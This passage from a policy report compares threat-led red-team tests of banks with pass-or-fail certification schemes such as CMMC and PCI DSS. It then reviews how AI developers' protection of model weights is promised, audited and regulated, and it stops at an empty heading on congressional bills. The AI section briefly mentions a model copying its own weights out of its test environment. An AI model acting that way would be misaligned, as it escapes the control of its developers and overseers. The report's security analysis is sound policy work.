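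In Norway, Norges Bank finds that security is persistently high, especially on systems exposed to the internet, but not always as high on the systems behind them. Firms buy a lot of security technology without adapting it enough to their own systems, so it misses warning signs and may give them a false sense of security. Firms with many separate IT systems often have weaker security than those with centralised ones.

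The tests also showed that many Norwegian firms depend on the same security companies and software. If an attack hit several customers of one provider at once, the provider might be unable to help them all. An authority can see this shared dependence only by comparing tests, and a separate grade for each firm would not reveal it.

These results agree with the UK reviews that an intruder who gets inside can often move around too easily. Different testers found this under different authorities, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to one scheme. But the testers' methods may exaggerate it. Buuri (2026), a Bank of Finland official, explains in the lecture *DORA and TLPT testing* that testers commonly start with some access, because breaking in can be noisy and expose the test early. Testers who start inside have more time to look for weaknesses there.

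Leg-ups would also make published flag counts hard to interpret. Buuri says one common mistake testers make is to treat the project as a test of their own skills and ask for help too late. Two equally secure banks could therefore lose different numbers of flags because one bank's testers asked for a leg-up in week 4 and the other's in week 9.

### How participants experienced the tests

Hielkema and Kleijmeer, who both worked at the Dutch central bank, say that trust between the programme's participants brought benefits. Their evidence is that firms learned from the tests, individually and as a group, and continued to invest money, time and effort. Sinn estimates that a single German test takes the outside companies about 145 working days, in addition to the tested firm's own work.

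A firm's willingness to repeat such a test suggests that it finds the results useful. Participation was voluntary, but a critical bank that learned little the first time still has reasons not to refuse its central bank, which weakens this evidence. The central bank's staff also have an interest in describing their programme as a success.

The Dutch experience partly explains why so little is public. Hielkema and Kleijmeer report that firms share lessons if they send people with the right expertise, if the person sharing controls what to reveal and when, and if they do so in person rather than in writing. Sharing lessons this way produces little written material for outsiders.

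When the programme began, there were concerns that firms would be less willing to undergo a "really daring" test if the findings led to immediate supervisory measures. The central bank therefore kept its test team separate from its supervisors. Wassink says that the team still doesn't pass results to the supervisors, and that it is the firm that informs them after the test. This supports the argument that consequences can make firms cautious, though nobody measured whether the separation made the tests more demanding.

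In Belgium, participants give feedback in a workshop after each test and in a national committee. The central bank used this feedback to rewrite its guide to the programme, and published the new version in December 2022. This is evidence that the tests themselves are improving, which may later improve firms' security.

### The first tests under DORA

The compulsory tests are only beginning to produce results. An official said that authorities had notified around 80 banking groups, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a discussion summary from a European financial policy forum. Norway's financial supervisor designated its first firms in spring 2026, giving priority to the sector's 15 to 20 largest firms responsible for critical infrastructure. In June, Norges Bank was still planning the tests with the designated firms.

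Buuri estimates that the whole process takes 12 to 18 months. A Norwegian firm that started in spring 2026 would finish between spring and autumn 2027. With the normal three-year interval between tests, the results of its second test would not arrive until about 2030.

By then the authorities should have much better data than they have published so far. The *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report format* (2026), a template from De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, lets firms record their results under the same headings, which makes the results easier to combine. If 80 banking groups each run the minimum of three scenarios, they will produce 240 results, enough to estimate how often attacks succeed across the sector to within about six percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice because scenarios at the same bank resemble one another.

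### Missing comparisons

None of these publications compares tested firms with similar untested ones. Even if UK firms had clearly improved between 2023 and 2025, the cause could have been the tests, larger security budgets, new regulation or the shock of attacks on other companies.

Simply comparing tested with untested firms would not solve this. In *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?*, De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank advise firms to have basic security in place before a test, partly to keep the number of findings manageable. Firms that follow this advice are likely to be safer than others before the test starts, and in the comparison that difference would look like an effect of the test.

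The effect of withholding a grade is even harder to isolate, because all of these tests are ungraded. A study would need to compare these firms with similar firms that had the same kind of test and received a grade.

The authorities also decide what to publish, and they combine the findings so that nobody can identify a firm. This protects firms from attackers, but it prevents outsiders from comparing a firm's first test with its second. The CBEST reviews don't report how many critical findings firms closed, how long the repairs took or how many findings they had to reopen. UK regulators probably have much of this information, since firms confirm to them when they close each action. The regulators could publish sector totals without helping a criminal choose a target.

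### Data that would settle the question

To find out whether firms become safer, authorities would need to compare two tests of the same firm. For each test, they should record the share of attack steps the defenders detected, the time the defenders took to contain the testers, and the flags the testers captured without a leg-up.

A single firm's results would rarely be enough to show that detection had improved. Suppose its defenders detect 10 of 40 steps in the first test and 18 of 40 in the second. Chance could explain this rise of 20 percentage points, even if the steps were independent. If 13 firms had the same results, the margin of error for the average rise would be only about six points.

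The two tests would also have to be similarly difficult. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between CBEST tests, and regulators will ask for reasons if they don't. New testers may find weaknesses that the previous team missed, but changing testers makes the results harder to compare. An authority could reserve part of each test for techniques from a secret standard set, and leave the testers free to choose the rest.

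An authority can't test every firm at once, and it would probably start with the most critical ones. To separate the effect of testing from other causes, it could draw lots to decide the order of the other firms, then compare those already tested with those still waiting. Both groups would need the same short attack exercise, because serious real attacks are too rare to show a difference between a few dozen firms.

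An authority could study grades in a similar way. After the tests, it could give a random half of the firms' boards a private grade with the findings, give the rest only the findings, and compare how quickly the firms made repairs. This would show whether a grade helps a head of security get money for repairs. To learn whether firms make a test easier when they expect a grade, the authority would have to announce the grade to half of the firms before they propose the scope, while they can still change the test. It could then compare which systems the firms include and how much information they give the testers.

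## How binary certification decides, and how it has performed

Certification schemes give a pass-or-fail verdict, which CBEST and TIBER-EU do not. Some have covered many thousands of organisations for more than ten years, so there is evidence about the effects of such verdicts. Certified firms make fewer insurance claims, but thieves have robbed some firms a few weeks after they passed an assessment.

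### How a US defence contractor qualifies

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Department of Defense's scheme for companies that handle its sensitive but unclassified information. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began introducing it in November 2025. In July 2026 it suspended the next phase, which would have made certification by an outside assessor a normal condition for many contracts. The rules for that certification still exist and explain in unusual detail how a binary decision works.

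| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Assessor under the full scheme | What a contract may demand now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The contractor | Self-assessment |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 | The contractor or a private assessor, depending on the contract | Self-assessment |
| 3 | The same, where the department expects more capable attackers | 24 more | The government | Nothing |

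The eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the online edition of the US regulation, sets out a six-step procedure for Level 2 certification with a private assessor.

1. **Scope.** The contractor identifies the systems that hold the protected information and those that protect them. It describes them in a security plan, without which the assessor can't complete the assessment.
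2. **Findings.** The assessor marks each of the 110 requirements as met, not met or not applicable. Each has several objectives, and failing one of them makes the whole requirement "not met". Draft policies don't count as evidence.
3. **Score.** The contractor starts with 110 points. The assessor subtracts five for a gap that could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of the information, three for a gap with a confined effect, and one for a gap with a limited or indirect effect.
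4. **Decision.** A contractor that meets everything receives final status. One with at least 80% of the points, which means 88, can receive conditional status if all its gaps are minor.
5. **Closing the gaps.** The contractor has 180 days to fix them and have an assessor confirm it.
6. **Upkeep.** A senior official of the company affirms every year that it still complies, and the company needs a new assessment after three years.

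The score can fall from 110 to −203. But the score alone does not decide the outcome, as the examples of three hypothetical contractors show.

| Contractor | Gaps | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 110 | Final status |
| B | 22 one-point requirements, all of a kind that can wait | 88 | Conditional status |
| C | One five-point requirement: it stores passwords in readable form | 105 | No status |

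Contractor C scores much higher than B but gets no certification, because the department decided that strengths elsewhere cannot make up for certain weaknesses, including readable passwords. The invented bank, by contrast, could propose its own date for dealing with the password in its shared folder.

Under the full scheme, a contractor without the required status cannot win the contract. Conditional status is enough for an award under the department's contracting rule (Federal Register, 2025), but it expires if the contractor misses the 180-day deadline. The contractor then can't win further contracts that require that level until it qualifies again, and the department can apply its ordinary contractual remedies to the current contract. Subcontractors that handle the same information need a status too. Government assessors can investigate a certified company, and their result overrides the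 certificate.

### Why the Pentagon suspended outside certification

The suspension came four months before the new phase was due to start on 10 November 2026. In *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, said the main reasons were the cost to small businesses and having too few assessors to finish in time.

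Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, published about six months before the deadline, puts the share of companies that had qualified at 1.4%. Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were around 100 third-party assessors, but experts wanted thousands.

Some companies that sell compliance services dispute the shortage. Bonnie (2026), in *CMMC Has Been in Enforcement for Months*, says there were enough assessors for current demand. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* finds that assessors were using about 8% of a capacity of 1,496 assessments, apparently per month, and attributes this to contractors not being ready. Both sides can be right, because assessors could have had enough capacity for current demand but too little to certify every company by the deadline. At full capacity, they could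 have completed about 6,000 assessments between the suspension and the deadline, but some 75,000 companies still lacked a certificate, and certifying them all would have taken more than four years. Not all of them would have needed a certificate on the first day, since the condition applied to new contracts, but a queue would have formed quickly if they had all become ready at once.

The US Small Business Administration estimates that outside certification can cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion a year. These figures probably include some of the cost of the security itself, which contractors must provide to the department whether or not anyone certifies it.

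The department told contracting officers to remove outside certification from new tenders, and from existing contracts at the next opportunity, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The Department of War's *About CMMC* says the programme may now require only self-assessments, at Levels 1 and 2. The government also carries out some assessments itself. Morgan Lewis' *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements but Cybersecurity Obligations Remain* (2026) warns that a false self-assessment remains risky because the government can sue under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it.

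Davies has since criticised the model as well as its cost. She told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security", and she wants to move away from checks at a single point in time. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the department received over 1,100 responses to its review, more than half of them supporting the pause. Assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies admitted that the department still had to work this out. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). In late October the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with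 CMMC* (2026).

The suspension shows a weakness of automatic consequences. When only 1.4% of suppliers qualify, the buyer has to exclude most of its suppliers or drop the condition, and the Pentagon chose to drop it. The suspension is not evidence that certified contractors were badly protected, because nobody has published a comparison of their breaches with those of other contractors.

### What a certificate does well

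Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that began in 2014, shows the advantages on a smaller scale. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and malware protection. A firm answers a questionnaire, a certification body checks the answers, and the certificate lasts a year. For the higher grade, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's systems.

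The duties under binary certification are clear. For example, a firm must install updates for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days, and its IT provider can follow that rule without an expert to interpret it. A list of findings from a threat-led test is more relevant to the firm that receives it, but other firms can learn much less from it about what they have to do.

A buyer without its own security staff can also act on the certificate, but could do little with forty confidential findings about each bidder. The UK government requires the certificate for some contracts, and a US contracting officer can look up a supplier's CMMC status in a database.

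An outside assessor also corrects firms that overrate themselves. The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on the scale that CMMC uses, but a consultant it later hired put the score at −142. The company waited almost a year to correct the score it had reported, and paid $4.6 million in a settlement that the US Department of Justice announced in 2025. This is only one firm, but two industry surveys support the same conclusion. Kovacs (2026) reports on them in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, published in the month after the suspension. The surveys come from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell compliance products and services and so have an interest in the results.

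The most quoted evidence that certification reduces harm is the UK government's statement that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But the government hasn't published a study that accounts for other differences between organisations with and without the controls. A firm that gets certified probably also makes backups and trains its staff, so it might have made few claims without the certificate.

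St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, required all of its roughly 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus certification and reported an 80% fall in security incidents. Self-selection is less of a problem here because every partner had to take part, not only the careful ones. However, the company could have made other improvements at the same time, and it has not published enough detail to rule that out.

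*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a Lancaster University study, examined the controls themselves. It worked through what would happen on typical small firms' networks if an attacker tried to exploit 200 vulnerabilities over the internet with widely available tools. The five controls fully or partly countered almost all of them. This is a good argument for holding weak firms to a minimum standard, since they mostly face that kind of attack. It is little evidence of how the controls would hold up against an intelligence service that writes its own tools, and it assumes that the firm has installed the controls and kept them working.

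HITRUST, a US certification body whose customers are mostly in healthcare, gives more recent figures. Its 2025 report says that 0.59% of its certified environments had a breach in the previous year. It is hard to judge whether that rate is low, because HITRUST doesn't give the rate for similar environments without a certificate and relies on its customers to report their breaches.

### Thefts from certified firms

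The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to shops, payment processors and others that handle card data. The card companies created it in 2004 and enforce it through contracts rather than law. The standard has twelve groups of requirements. The largest merchants need a yearly report, usually from an outside assessor, while most smaller ones assess themselves.

Two companies had passed their assessments before well-known thefts of card data. The US retailer Target was certified in September 2013, and thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from it that November. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, had passed its assessment when thieves took data on about 130 million cards in 2008. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the theft became public.

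Target had a system that detected the intruders' malware and raised alerts, but its staff did not act on them in time. An assessor can confirm that a company has installed such a system and that somebody reviews the alerts. A covert test like the one at the invented bank is a better way to find out whether that person will take the right alert seriously on a busy day.

Defenders of PCI DSS reply that these companies had stopped complying by the time of the theft. Verizon, which both assesses companies and investigates breaches, wrote in its 2015 compliance report that in ten years of investigations it had found no breached company that was fully compliant at the time of the breach. It also reported that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

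Together, the two numbers give some support to the standard. If compliance made no difference, roughly 29% of breached companies should have been compliant, and Verizon found none. But investigators who know that thieves got in will search until they find a gap, and they could find one at most companies. Companies that call in investigators may also differ from those that hire assessors.

The 28.6% figure is stronger evidence against the certificate than against the controls, because a buyer who relied on a certificate mid-year would usually have relied on something that was no longer true. Verizon's later figures also put full compliance at interim checks below half, at 27.9% of organisations in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. Annual affirmations like those in CMMC are meant to address this problem, but the company makes them itself.

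### Who applies, and who chooses the assessor

A certificate can attract untrustworthy applicants. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, studied seals that websites display to reassure visitors. He started from about half a million popular sites and compared those with and without seals, using independent safety ratings based on automated checks for problems such as unwanted software and spam. Of the sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites.

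His explanation is that a seal is worth most to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, so lax requirements give bad sites more reason than good ones to apply. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a rival with stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so certification itself was not the problem.

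In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised to conduct after the first certificate, and the company agreed to pay $200,000.

Edelman's result applies less well to a scheme that every supplier has to join. Under CMMC, careless and careful contractors need the same certificate for the same contract, so applying for one is not a sign of weakness. But a contractor still hires its own private assessor, as a bank hires its own red team, and has a reason to look for a lenient one.

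In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) describe how they tapped two models of card terminal common in British shops, one of them with a bent paperclip, and recorded the card details and the PIN. Both models had passed security evaluations by laboratories that the manufacturers had chosen and paid. Outsiders could not read the evaluation reports to see what the laboratories had tried.

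*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces most of banking's security certification back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense. In the military setting, the same government set the standard, bought the computer and suffered if it leaked information. With card terminals, the manufacturer needed a certificate, the banks needed terminals, and a customer could lose money if the bank refused to believe that a thief had copied the card. The customer had more to lose from a bad evaluation than any of the parties who arranged it.

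The article draws on cases and gives no failure rate, so it can't show how often certified terminals were insecure. The cases do suggest two remedies. The party that would suffer from a breach could choose the assessor, and outsiders could be allowed to read enough of the report to challenge it. CMMC uses the first remedy at Level 3, where the government assesses its own suppliers.

### Certifying controls or resistance to attack

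An assessor can certify a firm based on whether it has the required controls or whether an attack on it succeeded. Complaints that certified firms get robbed often confuse the two. CMMC assessors decide only whether a contractor has the required controls. Level 3 contractors must hold a penetration test every year, but the rules don't require a particular result. A contractor could also receive conditional status before holding its first test, because the test isn't among the requirements for that status.

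The two answers can differ in either direction. An assessor would probably have accepted the invented bank's gateway as a control, but the testers still approved a payment after receiving a clerk's login. Testers can also fail to compromise a firm with poor controls because they run out of time.

A decision about controls is easier to repeat, because two assessors who see the same evidence should reach the same answer. A contractor that fails also knows what to fix. A decision about resistance is closer to what the buyer wants to know, but it depends on the attacker, so it means little unless the attacker's skill and the length of the attack are stated. With few attempts, it can also wrongly pass or fail a contractor, as any pass mark can.

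Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products such as smart cards, is meant to include that statement. The manufacturer describes what the product should protect. A laboratory then checks the design, looks for vulnerabilities and attacks the product. The scheme's handbook, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, assigns points to each possible attack based on its difficulty. The following attack is invented, but the points come from the handbook's general table.

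| What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Up to two months of work | 7 |
| An expert | 6 |
| Design information that the manufacturer gives only to partners | 3 |
| Moderately difficult access to the product | 4 |
| Specialised equipment | 4 |
| **Total** | **24** |

To pass at the highest level, a product must have no workable attack scoring below 25 points, so this one fails. If the same attack took up to three months, it would score 27 and the product would pass. The threshold is as arbitrary as any pass mark, but the certificate indicates how much effort an attack should take, which neither CMMC nor a list of captured flags does.

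A laboratory can only score attacks it thinks of. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, extracted a secret key from a widely used security chip by measuring the electromagnetic signals it gave off. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. The attack required opening the device and using costly equipment, so most owners were in little danger, but evaluations at the highest level are supposed to cover attacks under those conditions. The laboratories had probably all looked in the same places, so their clean results were not independent evidence that the chip was secure.

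Some schemes combine both decisions:

- **PCI DSS** is mainly about controls, but it also requires a scan from the internet every three months. A company fails the scan if it has a vulnerability with a severity of 4 or more out of 10.
- **Cyber Essentials Plus** includes small attacks. The assessor sends harmless test files that imitate malware, for example, and the firm fails if its computers let them run.

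These tests work as pass-or-fail requirements because they are cheap, standard and easy to repeat. A firm that fails can fix the problem and retake the same test the next week. A 12-week covert attack has none of these advantages, and the defenders would know what to expect by the second attempt.

### Certificates with a repair plan

Certification is not strictly binary in practice, because most schemes give firms a chance to fix problems. A firm that fails Cyber Essentials gets two working days to make simple changes and resubmit its answers. A company that fails PCI DSS can declare itself non-compliant and submit an action plan with dates. FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, has traditionally given approved services 30, 90 or 180 days to fix known vulnerabilities, depending on severity.

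Under CMMC, an assessor marks a requirement as met even if the contractor has a temporary deficiency, as long as an operational plan shows progress on fixing it. Two contractors that both score 110 points may therefore have different amounts of work left to do.

The larger gaps go into the formal plan that conditional status depends on. That plan resembles the remediation plan after a threat-led test, but the two differ in how much the firm can decide.

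| | CMMC Level 2, conditional status from an outside assessor | Remediation plan under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that can wait | Minor ones only, and only with at least 88 points | Any, if the firm can justify it |
| Deadline | 180 days | Dates that the firm proposes |
| Who confirms the repair | An outside assessor | Mainly the firm, through checks that it arranges |
| If the firm misses the deadline | Its status expires | The supervisor decides what to do |

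The US plan is stricter on every point. The 88-point minimum requires a score for the whole firm, but an authority could attach the deadline and the outside check to a single finding from a threat-led test, along with an automatic consequence for missing the deadline. This would share a limitation with CMMC, where the assessor who returns within 180 days checks only the listed gaps and might not notice that the contractor had let another control lapse in the meantime.

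## How AI developers' protection of model weights is regulated and tested today

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers to protect their model weights against. The laws in force in December 2026 require the largest developers to adopt protective measures or describe them publicly, but none yet requires an outside team to test those measures by attacking them. Governments regularly test developers' models, but none appears to have published a test of the networks that hold the weights.

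### Five levels of attacker

The most widely used scale for model weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It describes five kinds of attacker by the people, time and money behind an operation, and sets a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop | Size of the operation |
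|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A capable professional looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and malicious insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading intelligence service on an ordinary operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable intelligence services on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

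*Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. They include using stolen passwords, tampering with a supplier's hardware and recruiting an employee as a spy. The report estimates which attackers could carry out each one.

A bank test is near the lower end of this scale. Sinn estimates that a German test takes the outside companies about 145 working days, which is more than the SL2 professional would spend but much less than ten people would spend over several months. The SL4 operation takes about 150 times as much work as the German test, so if a team with a bank test's budget failed to copy the weights, that would be very little evidence that a developer had reached SL4.

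The RAND report defines its security levels by the attacker a developer could stop, but it also recommends measures for each level, which it calls preliminary. "We are at SL3" can therefore mean that a developer has the recommended measures or that it would stop a crime syndicate. The report's general recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hiring outside red teams that imitate realistic attackers.

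### What others have built on the scale

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out the top level, SL5, as requirements that a developer can build to. It adapts NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, to AI data centres. The first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a developer has to plan these years ahead to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard claims only that the resulting defences "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority operation. In its 2024 report, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected developers to need help from national security agencies. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has since proposed a national programme to reach it.

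Nevo also warns that AI models will make attackers with few resources more dangerous. This is a problem for the scale, which measures attackers mainly by people and money. If ten criminals with good AI agents can do what took 100 people in 2024, a developer's security level can drop even if its systems stay the same.

Attackers can obtain what a developer knows without stealing its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the methods behind a model, with 44 ways to attack them and five separate levels. These secrets are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. An outsider can also train a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is called distillation. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in September the National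 Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of US models. Distillation doesn't require the weights, so it could succeed even against a developer at SL5.

### What developers have promised

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that link protection to how dangerous a model could be. Their security targets are hard to compare.

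| Developer | Framework | Security target |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, security standard in use since May 2025 | Stop most criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. The target leaves out states that single out the company and insiders with privileged access |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Recommends RAND levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's capabilities |
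| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Lists types of control, such as access management and outside audits, but no RAND level |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 version | Stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state |

Of the four developers, only Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels directly. Anthropic's target is roughly SL3 without protection against the most dangerous insiders. None of the four currently commits to stopping a foreign intelligence service that is determined to steal a particular model, although Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

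Google DeepMind says that strong security protects society only if other developers with similar models adopt it too. A thief who can't get into the best-defended company may be able to steal a nearly equivalent model from a less secure one.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which works because the files are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is 10 megabits per second (both numbers are invented), an intruder needs more than 18 days to copy it, which gives defenders time to notice. An intruder who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some quality, would still need more than four days. A red team could test this limit by trying to move a harmless file of the same size.

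In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of any model that reaches the most dangerous category until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Anthropic had made a broader promise not to train more capable models without adequate protection, but dropped it when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It argued that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if its rivals carried on. With both promises, the company itself decides whether the condition for stopping is met, and it can change the policy.

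### Who checks the promises

Most outside checks that developers advertise are ordinary business audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports, which give an accounting firm's opinion of a company's security controls, and certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These audits show customers that a supplier handles their data carefully. The company chooses which systems the audit covers, and neither the report nor the certificate states what kind of attacker the company could stop.

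A new kind of auditor is about to arrive in the United States. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
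- a committee of the board that receives all of their reports.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

The accord's audits are unlikely to reveal much about weight security. The risks Mascellino describes come from the models themselves, such as help with biological weapons or hacking into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the auditors' task as checking whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A control that keeps a model inside its test environment may also stop it from copying its own weights to the internet, but it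 does little to stop an employee with a valid login from stealing them.

No leading developer appears to have published the full result of an outside team's attempt to steal its weights. Developers have good reasons to keep the details secret, but they could disclose how long the team had, which attacker it imitated, how much help it received and whether it reached the weights. Without this information, outsiders can compare developers' security promises but not their test results.

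The best-known leaks happened without a break-in, after developers had shared weights with outsiders. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had given them to selected researchers. In 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. Copies that a developer's own staff keep outside the main data centre are also a risk. According to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still hold weights. A test confined to the data centre would miss all of these routes.

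### European law: measures against attackers that the developer names

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that these developers can use to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the law in some other way.

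The code asks a developer to do four things:

1. **Set a security goal.** The developer names the attackers it intends to stop. They must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state.
2. **Take measures that meet the goal.** The code lists a register of every place that holds a copy of the weights, encryption, background checks and limits on what people can extract through the software that uses the weights. The developer may choose other measures that achieve the same.
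3. **Test the measures.** The code includes outside security reviews and frequent attacks by red teams.
4. **Report to the AI Office.** This is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Drafts of the code named RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text lets each developer set its own security goal. Two companies can therefore both follow the code while aiming to defend against quite different attackers. A more ambitious goal is also harder to meet, which may encourage companies to set modest ones.

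The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To fine a developer for poor security, it would have to decide that the protection was inadequate. It makes this yes-or-no decision only if it opens a case, and a developer it doesn't investigate receives no certificate. The Act's provisions on evaluation concern models and don't expressly allow the Commission to stage a covert attack on a developer's network.

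### State laws: published frameworks, and audits from 2028

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, by insiders as well as outsiders. The law does not specify how strong this protection must be, and the company may redact details that would help an attacker. A company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

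New York's RAISE Act creates similar duties from January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The approach has spread well beyond these states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on frameworks that developers publish and put into practice.

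In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a spy who copied a model and used it quietly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft did not require actual harm in its definition of such incidents. The European code does not require an injury either, and gives developers five days to report a serious security breach in which somebody takes the weights. All of these duties depend on the developer noticing the theft.

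Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will probably judge a developer largely against its own published framework. If so, they will give yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the company encrypts its weights as promised. This would resemble a CMMC assessment, except that each developer would write its own requirements, so a company that promised little would find it easier to pass.

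### Requirements for US defence suppliers

The US government could also set security levels through its contracts. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (US Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. It defines these systems as including model weights, along with source code, training data and details of training methods.

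The section comes closer to RAND's scale than any other US law. It requires protection proportional to the damage that theft or tampering would do to national security, with priority for the most capable systems. The strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks that the US government uses for intelligence and military command. The Pentagon must then write the requirements into its contracts with companies that develop, store or host AI for it.

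But the text gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion. The Pentagon has to weigh the security benefits against the downside of slowing AI development. It must cover insider threats from its own workforce, but the list does not mention the developer's employees, who have much easier access to the weights. The rules also apply only to systems that the Pentagon acquires, so a developer's most powerful internal model could fall outside them. In practice, though, a developer that keeps all its weights on the same systems might have to protect them all to the same standard.

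Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build, as far as feasible, on existing programmes, including CMMC. It does not itself require a pass-or-fail decision on each supplier. If the Pentagon followed CMMC's model, though, it would have to decide whether each developer protects its weights well enough. It has suspended CMMC's wider use of outside assessors, so for now such a decision might rest on the developer's own assessment.

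Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026, and that CMMC took years to move from a similar provision to actual requirements. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion piece, notes that the June date has passed. No finished framework appears to be public. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) describes a proposal from October to add reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

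### The bills before Congress

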